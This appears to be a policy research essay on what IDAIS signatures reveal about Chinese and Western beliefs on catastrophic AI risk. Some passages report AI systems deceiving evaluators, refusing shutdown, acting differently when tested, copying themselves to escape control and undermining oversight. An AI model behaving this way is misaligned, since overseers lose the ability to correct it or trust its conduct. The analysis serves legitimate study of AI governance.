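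Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed in Venice, but according to the organisers she joined on the second day with the policymakers to whom the scientists presented their text, so she was closer to its first audience than to its writers. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' report on the meeting, also lists Hinton among the attendees, although he reportedly joined remotely.

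Yann LeCun's name is also absent from all four lists. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so he is as eminent as anybody who signed. Hinton and Bengio, who both signed IDAIS statements, are worried about AI risk, and LeCun is not. In October 2026 he also did not sign a letter from about 400 scientists supporting international oversight of AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that he attributes recent security incidents mainly to engineering failures. It is unknown whether the IDAIS organisers ever asked him.

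SAIF could clear up much of this without revealing what anyone said in private. For each meeting, it could publish how many people it invited, how many declined, how many attended and how many attendees did not sign, with separate figures for China. The number of attendees who did not sign would be the most useful, because they had heard the arguments and seen the wording. People who declined an invitation may have been busy and have no opinion on the text.

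Even these figures would need interpretation. If 14 China-based people attended in Beijing and 13 signed, concern might be widespread, or the organisers might have invited people who were likely to sign. Telling which would require knowing how they chose whom to invite. It would help most if they had followed a rule fixed in advance. Suppose SAIF had invited the technical heads of the ten Chinese companies that spend most on training AI models, whatever their views, and seven had signed. That list would be shorter and less distinguished than any of the existing ones, but it would be better evidence of what people in Chinese AI believe.

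## What signatories say and do on their own

The organisers chose whom to invite, so the lists of signatories are poor evidence about Chinese AI researchers in general. Each signature can still show what the signatory believes, and perhaps what their university, company or ministry will tolerate. How much it shows about either depends on whether they signed in a personal capacity, that is, without committing their employer.

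It is hard to find a written explanation of whether IDAIS signatories speak for themselves or for their institutions. The London statement has no sentence about this in either the English or the Chinese text that Tsinghua AIR published. The claims in the Oxford and Beijing statements don't address it, and neither do the organisers' accounts of the Venice and Shanghai meetings. IDAIS lists most signatories with their posts but does not explain whether this is to identify them or to lend weight to the text.

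The IDAIS statements could make clear in one line whether signatories speak for their institutions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, a warning about AI and the life sciences, includes a note under the names that affiliations "do not imply institutional endorsement". Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both that warning and IDAIS statements. Without such a note, the same person can appear to a foreign minister as a Tsinghua dean and to critics of the text at home as a private citizen. This ambiguity may be convenient for signatories even if nobody planned it.

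It is still sensible to assume that the signatories signed for themselves. A dean cannot commit a university to a view on human extinction by attending a meeting, and the organisers do not suggest in their accounts that any dean did.

### What permission and prestige do to the evidence

A ministry's delegate has to repeat the ministry's position, whatever the delegate privately thinks, while a professor who disagrees with a statement can decline to sign it. So if people signed "only as individuals", as the objection goes, their signatures are weak evidence of what their institutions believe but may be good evidence of what they believe themselves.

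That advantage is smaller if signatories needed permission to sign, and it is unclear whether any of those based in China did. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, describes a system in which university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and academics are a main channel for policy ideas. A professor in that system would probably want to know that a statement was acceptable before signing it, even if no rule required this.

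A need for permission does less damage to the evidence than one might expect, and encouragement does more. Suppose again that Yao would sign 90% of the texts he believed and 10% of those he doubted, which gives his signature a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of belief. If his university refused half of all requests regardless of what he believed, the figures would drop to 45% and 5%, and the ratio would still be 9. But suppose that officials wanted a Chinese presence at the meeting and let it be known that they would welcome signatures. Perhaps people in his position would then sign 95% of the texts they believed and 45% of those they doubted, and the ratio would fall to

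0.95 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 2.1

A joint statement can also leave out claims that some participants could not sign. The London statement does not warn about governments that misuse AI. If the China-based participants could not have signed such a warning, its absence does not show that they think governments are harmless.

Prestige has much the same effect as encouragement. Signatories' names appear beside those of several Turing Award winners, and in Beijing and Shanghai participants also met senior officials. This prestige is worth more to an assistant professor than to Yao, who already has a Turing Award and, as Singer and colleagues note, a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping.

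Western signatories face similar pressures. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of AI companies, had 1,134 signatories by 28 July 2026, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may just like privacy, but others presumably expected trouble at work. Employees could also feel pressure to sign. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed by name, and 533 of the 1,134 signatories work for his company. Employees who see their boss's name on a list have a reason to add their own, as an assistant professor at Tsinghua might when the dean has signed.

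American academics also had to consider the political mood in Washington. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues reported that the US government had put the Beijing Academy of AI, a host of the 2024 meeting, on a list of organisations subject to export controls. Legislators had proposed restricting AI research with China, and Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" that February. Signing a statement in Shanghai in July was unlikely to win favour with these politicians. It would have been more welcome to the colleagues and funders who already worried about AI, on whom several Western signatories depend for their careers.

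### What Yao, Zhang and Xue wrote elsewhere

Three Tsinghua signatories, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, also put their names to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* ten weeks after the Beijing meeting. The paper gives a longer and more detailed warning than the IDAIS statement, which suggests that they did not sign the statement merely out of politeness.

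The paper explains how people might lose control of AI, which the Beijing statement does not. Developers train AI systems with reward signals that usually fail to capture everything they want, so a system may learn to follow its instructions literally without doing what the developers intended. Training data never cover every situation, so it may also pursue unwanted goals in new ones. Such a system could win people's trust, acquire resources, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers to avoid human intervention. People could also lose control without any scheming by the system if companies and armies gave it important roles for the sake of efficiency. Bengio and colleagues warned that the loss of control could be irreversible and could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity".

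These are causal beliefs of the kind Haas required of an epistemic community, and three China-based signatories stated them in a paper they co-wrote with Bengio and Hinton. They also wrote that they did not know how AI would develop, and they asked readers only to take seriously the possibility that AI systems will outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next. They described current tests for dangerous capabilities as spot checks that could not reliably rule such capabilities out.

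The paper is still a joint text, and some of its many authors may have read the passage on reward signals quickly. Xue, a policy scholar, probably relied on his co-authors for it. The paper also shares material with the statements, including the demand that at least one third of AI research budgets go to safety. But scientists expect colleagues to question them about a paper in *Science*, so the three had more reason to read it closely than they would have had with a press release.

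Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management then posted the paper on its website in English and Chinese, and identified all three by their Tsinghua positions. The Chinese version keeps the warning about extinction (灭绝) and a remark about pervasive surveillance. It omits whistleblower protections and incident reporting from the list of things regulators should require, and changes "license" to "manage" (管理) in the recommendation that governments license the development of exceptionally capable systems. The translator also shortened other passages in the same part of the paper, so political caution is only one possible explanation. Still, part of a leading state university was willing to tell Chinese readers that AI might wipe out humanity, which is better evidence that institutions tolerate this view than a professor's name on a foreign website.

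Yao has gone further on his own. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. As Singer and colleagues quote him, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", and he had no doubt about it. The IDAIS signatories had written only that AI "may pose" an existential risk. Yao had no co-authors to satisfy in this speech, and he gave it in China, where an unwelcome remark could have harmed him more than it would have in Oxford.

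Yao sounded less alarmed in his interview with Yicai Global in July 2025, just after the Shanghai meeting. He thought that artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level abilities in all areas, was arriving faster than expected. But he said that people worldwide could enjoy better lives if safety governance was done well, and he recommended Shanghai as a centre for such work. He also said that several experts had argued that people might struggle to control an AI smarter than themselves. He may have become more cautious about making this claim himself, or the reporter may have chosen to attribute it to other experts, since the article mostly paraphrases him.

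The more useful part of the interview is the reason Yao gave. He said that AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, lacks theoretical guarantees. Yao won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, where researchers prove what an algorithm will do. Someone with that background may find the lack of such proofs alarming even if the experiments behind the Shanghai statement fail to replicate.

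### Disagreements among signatories

Zeng Yi signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements and has since criticised the five red lines he endorsed in Beijing. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues called the list "somewhat ad hoc" and objected that it lacked a theory to explain and justify the choice of these five over others. They acknowledged that the list was a first step, and they did not reject the idea of red lines.

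Zeng and colleagues proposed deriving the lines from the way a disaster would unfold. Something triggers a failure, the AI system starts to cause harm, and the harm grows until it threatens human existence. A good set of red lines would filter out dangerous triggers, allow people to react quickly to failures, and slow the growth of the harm. From this they derived four:

- AI must not bypass effective human oversight.
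- AI must not help anyone act against a whole population without its consent.
- AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or the environment without authorisation.
- AI must not do independent research on technologies that do not benefit humanity.

Zeng and colleagues fitted all five Beijing red lines into this scheme. Deception and power seeking come under oversight, cyberattacks under infrastructure, and weapons and self-replication under research. They also included a red line about acting against a population, which the Beijing signatories had not covered. It addresses mass surveillance, control and manipulation, a bold subject for a scientist at a Chinese state academy. They allowed an exception where society has approved the action, through democratic processes or individual consent, and a government could probably use that exception. Even so, including this red line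 suggests that Zeng does not limit himself to what is safe to sign.

Zeng's disagreement is more fundamental in his talk slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, which treat risk prevention as the "passive" approach and a search for symbiosis between people and AI as the "active" one. He insists on "meaningful and sufficient human control", but also holds that aligning AI with human values is not enough, because human values will themselves have to adapt to a society shared with AI. He wants red lines for people as well as for machines. The Shanghai signatories called for AI that stays aligned with human intentions and values, but someone who expects those values to change could understand that aim very differently.

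There is no evidence that Zeng refused to sign the Shanghai statement, so we can't assume that this explains why his name is missing from the list. He later endorsed the September 2025 global call for red lines. The call's website, *Red Lines*, quotes him as saying that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting", a phrase close to the teaching of the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, whom he also quotes in his slides. Zeng seems to believe firmly that AI could destroy humanity, and Singer and colleagues report that he has warned the UN Security Council of possible extinction. He disagrees with some fellow signatories about how to justify the red lines and what relationship with AI they should lead to.

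Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now heads a security research centre at Tsinghua, disagrees with Bengio about releasing powerful models openly, so that anyone can download them. Bengio has warned that this could lead to catastrophe. In a February 2025 article in the *South China Morning Post*, Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Both had signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and both signed again in Shanghai five months after her article.

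Many leading developers of open models are Chinese, so Fu's argument also suits her country's interests, though that does not make it wrong. But if two signatories disagree about whether openness makes AI safer, they do not share what Haas calls causal beliefs about one of the main choices a developer faces, even if both sincerely fear a catastrophe.

### Officials in the room

The *Financial Times* read the participants' contact with senior Chinese officials as tacit official endorsement. That is a fair reading of the meetings themselves, since foreign scientists could hardly discuss human extinction with senior officials in Beijing against the government's wishes.

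The Beijing meeting is much weaker evidence that the officials believed what they heard. The organisers do not name them or their ministries in the accounts. The officials' reported enthusiasm may have been politeness towards three Turing Award winners, and an official can like a call for international cooperation without fearing that AI will escape control. An official who thought the subject far-fetched might still have attended to learn what worried the Americans.

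In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a reference in forming policies and regulations. This is a stronger claim than tacit endorsement. Zhang convened the series and is well connected, so he may know, but he did not name a policy.

Some signatories matter because they are close to the state. Fu is listed without a post, but so are Dan Baer, Benjamin Prud'homme and Maria Eitel, so the omission may not reflect a diplomat's caution. Wei Kai, who signed in Shanghai, has a clearer tie to the state. He directs the AI institute of CAICT, the industry ministry's academy, and his colleague Hu Naying signed with him. IDAIS lists no serving American or British government official under any of the first four statements.

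The two CAICT employees who signed a public text about AI systems that undermine human control probably had their ministry in mind when they did so. Their signatures suggest that the ministry tolerated the claim. CAICT's requests to Chinese companies are better evidence of whether the ministry accepted it, and CAICT published a document on those requests the day after the Shanghai meeting closed.

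### What the companies promised

The statements contain specific requests for developers, which we can compare with what the signatories' own companies did. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. Two months later, at the Seoul AI Summit, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers pledged to write safety frameworks with risk thresholds that trigger protective measures.

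The Beijing meeting may have persuaded Zhang Peng, but the timing fits equally well if his company was already open to such promises and sent him, its chief executive, for that reason. A company evidently did not need an IDAIS signatory to make the pledge, since two other Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined the commitments in 2025 and nobody from either company is on the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

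ByteDance's head of research also signed in Beijing, but there is less to report about the company's own safety measures. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that the industry ministry guides. Singer and colleagues name DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent among the seventeen but do not give the full list. They mention no safety measure by ByteDance.

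Anthropic has done some of what the signatories requested, but the statements do not seem to be the reason. Sam Bowman, a member of its technical staff, signed in Venice and Shanghai. Anthropic had already held back Mythos Preview when the London signatories asked for delayed release of models with dangerous cyber capabilities, so the signatories are more likely to have learned from the company than to have influenced it.

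The China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework covers the whole Chinese industry. According to ITHome's report *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), CAICT led the work and released the framework on 26 July 2025 with Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. This table compares the framework's seven voluntary commitments with requests from the IDAIS statements.

| Request in an IDAIS statement | China's framework of July 2025 |
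|---|---|
| Safety evaluations and attempts to break the model before release (Shanghai 2025) | Expert teams test models in this way before each release or update |
| Monitoring after release (Shanghai 2025) | Risk management throughout development and deployment |
| Global, verifiable red lines (Shanghai 2025) | None; companies set their own "realistic" risk baselines |
| Independent audit of safety claims (Venice 2024) | None; companies disclose their practices and accept public oversight |
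| One third of AI research budgets for safety (Oxford 2023, Beijing 2024) | No figure |
| Registration of the most capable models (Oxford 2023, Beijing 2024) | None |

The framework also covers data security, infrastructure and transparency. Its section on frontier risks calls for companies to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations, but none of the seven commitments covers systems that deceive their developers or escape control. Although Wei and Hu had just signed a statement that some systems already work against their creators, their academy did not ask companies to do anything specific about it.

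The framework was probably finished before the Shanghai statement, so it cannot show how CAICT responded to that text. But the Beijing red lines had been public for sixteen months, and CAICT could have included at least one if it considered them established. CAICT may have judged that companies would not accept more. It may also have agreed with the signatories about testing, which is useful for many reasons, but not about loss of control.

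### A safety institute made of signatories

CAICT released the framework at a meeting of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI. Singer and colleagues single out four people who helped build it: Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng. All four have signed IDAIS statements. Xue's governance institute and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the association's launch in Paris in February 2025.

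The launch document contains the clearest trace of IDAIS in any of these bodies' texts. It proposes to "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and to set early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Venice signatories had asked for further scientific consensus on risks and red lines, and for early-warning thresholds, five months before. The Chinese version of the launch document even includes the word "further" (进一步), so it was very likely written with the Venice statement at hand. But the Chinese version asks only for early warning (预警) of dangerous systems, and the more demanding request for thresholds appears only in the version for foreigners.

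This shows that the signatories influenced an organisation they helped to create, but it is less clear whether they influenced the government. Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that official backing for CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They describe its main task as representing China abroad. CnAISDA did not appear to have its own budget, staff or research teams, and its website seemed to exist only in English. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order.

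Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department had given it. They thought it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body. ITHome reports that the head of one of the commission's centres spoke at CnAISDA's Shanghai meeting in July 2025, as did an executive vice mayor of the city. This is consistent with the commission's support but does not prove it.

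Singer and colleagues call the founders' concern authentic and do not think the government's motives cast doubt on it. Scientists who feared a catastrophe wanted an institute, and the government could use one to get a seat at international meetings, so the scientists got their institute without the powers to test Chinese models. Status probably mattered as well. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing to become China's official institute, which they could have done whether or not they were worried about AI.

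The best evidence that the signatories made a difference is the subject that China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes chose to discuss. Ten jurisdictions had an institute by the time of the Paris summit, so the government's wish to take part would explain why China set up some kind of counterpart. It does less to explain the choice of subject. France and India had announced their institutes the month before, and neither discussed the possibility that people might struggle to keep advanced AI under control. China could have done the same and still taken part. Instead, China's representatives presented a document on catastrophic and existential risks, in language that several of them had already signed in Venice.

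The July 2025 framework is mixed evidence of the signatories' influence. ITHome reports that its two main additions to the AIIA's December 2024 commitments were international cooperation on safety governance and the prevention of frontier risks. The first is to be expected from a government that wants to take part in global governance, but the signatories had been asking for the second. CAICT said it would work with the companies on disclosure and testing to put the framework into practice. If those tests came to cover deception or self-replication, and the results could delay a release, the signatories could reasonably claim to have changed how Chinese companies build AI.

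## Views of people who did not sign

Most AI researchers and officials in China and the West have never attended an IDAIS meeting, and the signatories' speeches and projects reveal little about what the others think. The direct way to find out would be to ask a few hundred AI researchers in China and a few hundred in the West the same questions. A brief search found no such poll, though one may exist. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from polls of other groups, commentary, official documents and the work of larger expert gatherings.

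### Polls of researchers and students

The closest recent poll, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), surveyed 111 AI professionals and compared their answers by occupation instead of country. Safety researchers mostly wanted artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry had more varied preferences. There was little consensus even within each group. The sample was small and probably included only eight safety researchers, since they made up 9.3% of respondents and the published percentages fit 86 answers better than 111.

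Older polls have other problems. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

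A survey on AI risk will overstate the field's concern if sceptics are less likely to answer it. In a hypothetical field where a quarter of researchers are worried, if 30% of them answer and only 10% of the others do, half of the answers will come from worried researchers. The IDAIS signatory lists can overstate concern in the same way.

An earlier survey by Dreksler, Horowitz, Dafoe and colleagues reached 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Many researchers from both China and the West publish at such conferences, so a pollster could make the missing comparison between the two groups by repeating that design and asking respondents where they work.

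The best data on China covers students. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* describes a 2024 poll in which students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. About a quarter thought that AI would develop safely whether or not China and the United States cooperated. In comments on the same article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one of the pollsters wrote that most surveys of Chinese citizens had found less concern than in the West. The team had translated questions from Western surveys to allow direct comparison, but conceded that there is far less data from China. Another commenter doubted that the results were comparable.

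This poll of students is some evidence that educated Chinese people worried less about AI than Westerners did in 2024. But students are not AI researchers, and the poll came before the Shanghai statement and the security incidents of 2026.

### Chan's argument about China

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, thinks Western safety experts too often assume China shares their worries. In a September 2026 article, he argued that Chinese leaders and company founders do not warn that superhuman AI threatens human existence the way Sam Altman of OpenAI did in 2015. He wrote that such fears are not central to Chinese policy or to the culture of Chinese technology companies.

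Chan's explanation concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop better ones. American companies concentrate on this, and some people fear that it could speed up progress until nobody controls the process. American technology leaders think that point may be near. Chinese companies also work on self-improvement, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they believe that point is far off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and they prioritize secure supply chains and the use of AI throughout the economy. Chan concludes that these policymakers have little reason to accept a slowdown, especially while Chinese companies are trying to catch up.

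Limited computing power explains why Chinese companies would not expect to reach the takeoff themselves, but it is a weaker explanation for why they would think it distant for everyone. An American system that escaped human control would be a problem for China as well, and Chan notes that the Chinese state press has given plenty of coverage to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Chinese executives may doubt what American companies say about their progress, or they may spend more time thinking about the progress of their own companies.

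Chan's description of company leaders has exceptions. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI signed the Beijing warning about existential risks, and a co-founder of Stepfun signed in Shanghai. Two exceptions do not refute a claim about a whole industry.

Chan's account of what Chinese officials fear instead is more convincing, because he can point to rules. He says officials worry about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that give the "wrong" answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, psychological dependence, harm to children, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. Developers must register most new public-facing models and put them through tests before release. Other rules cover humanlike chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content.

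The registration rule resembles a demand in the first three IDAIS statements, but its purpose is different. The signatories wanted governments to know about the most capable models, whereas Chinese regulators mostly want to know what models will tell the public. The similarity in policy therefore does not show that the two groups share beliefs about AI risk.

### What Chinese officials have said

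MIRI's July 2026 memo seems to support the opposite view, but MIRI campaigns for an international agreement to restrain AI and selected the statements to fit that goal.

In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious and severe threat that people ignore. Chinese diplomats were therefore talking about control of AI three years before Xi Jinping's remark about loss of control in July 2026, which differed in coming from a higher-ranking speaker.

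The first seven of the memo's twelve entries cover Chinese leaders, diplomats, ministries and international declarations, and none of the quotations mentions human extinction. The warnings about extinction or existential risk are in the last five entries and come from Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and Xiao Qian. Yao and Zeng are IDAIS signatories. Xiao is the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, whose founding chair is the signatory Fu Ying. The strongest language therefore comes mostly from people who signed IDAIS statements, so it cannot count as a second source for what the signatories believe.

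Chan also knew of Xi's remark, and counted it among some "limited signs" that Beijing was starting to take large-scale threats more seriously. He added that a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had warned of "extreme loss of control". Both accounts can be factually right, because Chinese officials do talk about losing control of AI but spend much more effort on other things.

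An article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gives some idea of the order of priorities. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises his six risks:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and fake accounts to threaten political security.
2. AI transforms cyberattack and defence.
3. Secrets leak on a large scale, partly because people in China enter sensitive data into foreign AI products.
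4. Some countries use their lead in AI to restrict others' access to technology.
5. AI develops faster than laws and institutions can adapt.
6. AI changes the nature of war.

The list in this summary does not include an AI system escaping human control. A security minister's job is to focus on enemies, so the omission is weaker evidence of what the rest of the government thinks. In September, by contrast, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and said that the United Nations should play the main role. He was answering a question about warnings from the American AI industry, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

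### Framework 3.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is a more technical statement of what Chinese authorities regard as a risk. A national committee on cybersecurity standards released it on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the CAC, after publishing earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. The announcement on the state news agency's website, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes the framework as an updated classification of risks with revised technical and governance measures.

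Concern about loss of control was already growing before this version. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that a new Chinese standards roadmap showed increasing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary on the third version, reports that the drafters included all the catastrophic risks that American politicians discuss. They also analysed real cases in which models had deceived evaluators or refused commands to shut down. The Shanghai signatories made a similar claim in July 2025 about systems that undermine their creators' control. Twenty-six research institutes, universities and companies took part in the drafting, and the claim has evidently moved from a declaration by 32 people into technical guidance under a state regulator.

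But the drafters also listed many other risks, including threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and the constraints that carbon targets place on AI. According to OhmyNews, they classed supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. An American official would call those controls a safety measure. The drafters included loss of control, which shows that they accept it as a possible danger, but its place in such a long list reveals little about how likely or serious they think it is.

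In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state broadcaster 央广网, a CAC official names fairly mundane gaps in current checks: contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and poorly tested safeguards. Another expert describes an assessment system that combines companies' own evaluations with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. If companies have to follow it, this system would be closer than the voluntary commitments of July 2025 to the independent audits that the Venice signatories wanted.

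### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has hosted two expert meetings that drew on a much wider group than IDAIS. The first, in April 2025, led to a text that divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. After the second, in May 2026, the contributors added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. According to Singapore AISI, more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition.

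The two groups overlap most on the 14-member steering committee, which includes all four IDAIS conveners and the signatories Xue Lan and Brian Tse. At least nine people on the longer list of contributors have also signed an IDAIS statement, among them Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks, Tian Tian, Xu Wei and Pan Xudong, which brings the total to at least 15. The full number may be higher, but it would have to be several times higher for signatories to make up most of the group.

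The other contributors include employees of Alibaba, Huawei and Ant Group, three large Chinese companies with no known IDAIS signatory, and people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Four contributors from the Shanghai AI Laboratory are not listed as signatories of any of the first four statements. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, is on the steering committee. He attended the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai but did not sign the statement. His role in Singapore makes it less likely that this was because he thought the whole subject of AI risk was exaggerated.

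The contributors agreed mainly on research priorities, but they also made factual claims. They wrote that new cyber capabilities had abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They also said that AI systems had surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that users could consistently get around the safeguards. They wrote that behaviour that undermines human oversight is "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss-of-control scenarios.

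The last claim is narrow. An engineer can confirm that a test is less useful if a model recognises it and behaves better during it, without having any opinion about human extinction. According to a note in the text, contributors speak in their individual capacities, and a person named among a hundred others may have worked on only one section. The text is still better evidence of wider agreement than an IDAIS statement, because its contributors include developers who might prefer to play down these problems.

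A companion report from the same meeting sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. The principles include giving an agent only the access it needs, assigning it a traceable identity, and keeping people in charge. According to OhmyNews, Framework 3.0, published two months later, asks for much the same: a unique identity, minimal permissions, human approval of risky operations, and withdrawal of an agent's credentials when it is retired. However, limiting access is ordinary computer security, and a company would want it to guard against an agent's mistakes as much as against scheming.

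*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a closed discussion also saw the summer's diplomatic forums converging on a common set of risks, including cyberattacks, biosecurity and labour disruption. They attributed this partly to the International AI Safety Report and the report of the United Nations' scientific panel. Yoshua Bengio, an IDAIS signatory, chairs the first and co-chairs the panel behind the second, so this convergence is not wholly separate from IDAIS, though many other experts worked on both reports.

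### An alert channel without thresholds

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Later that week the two presidents agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, which gives some indication of their governments' beliefs about AI risk.

The governments then described the agreement in slightly different words, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. Asked about the name, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" (quoted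 in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*) but kept its own. "Superintelligence" normally means AI far beyond human ability, so a reader could mistake the American title for a joint statement about such systems.

Bessent set out larger aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The London signatories had asked for such testing. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

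Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account the next day, the main result on AI was an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi speaks more generally, calling for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

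The governments' most specific agreement is about military command, which the signatories had not covered in their five Beijing red lines. The agreement is also easy to support for reasons unrelated to a rogue AI. A general may distrust a machine's judgement, or fear that two automated systems will start a war by accident.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, said the alert channel could work between rivals because it does not require strategic trust and only "acknowledges the existence of shared vulnerabilities" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). That is a fair description of what the channel demonstrates, since two governments can agree that something might hurt them both while disagreeing about its cause and probability.

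### Disagreement inside the West

Western views on AI risk are divided, and the Chinese government has also expressed concern. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to ETV Bharat. On 14 September, Trump dismissed such concerns as a "global warming scam" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The next day, the Chinese foreign ministry called for safeguards against AI getting out of control.

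Yann LeCun, who is sceptical, and Dietterich, who refused to answer the AI Impacts questions, both belong to the American research community. Yao warns that people are "going to be eliminated" if they do nothing, a view closer to Hubinger's than to LeCun's, Dietterich's or that of China's security minister.

Governments also differ from most other groups in their priorities for AI. Tanner and colleagues report that the United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions before its July dialogue on AI. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. An official in Beijing may therefore share more priorities with officials in other countries than with a safety researcher at Tsinghua.

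### Cyberattacks as the strongest common belief

The belief that AI makes cyberattacks easier and more dangerous has spread furthest beyond the signatories. Chen Yixin wrote that AI has greatly reduced the skill and money an attacker needs, and that it seriously endangers China's critical infrastructure. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and a cyber version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as landmarks. The London signatories had made much the same claim about skill, and Chen has no obvious connection with IDAIS. His ministry also has its own information about attacks on China, although his choice of models suggests he relied at least partly on American developers' announcements.

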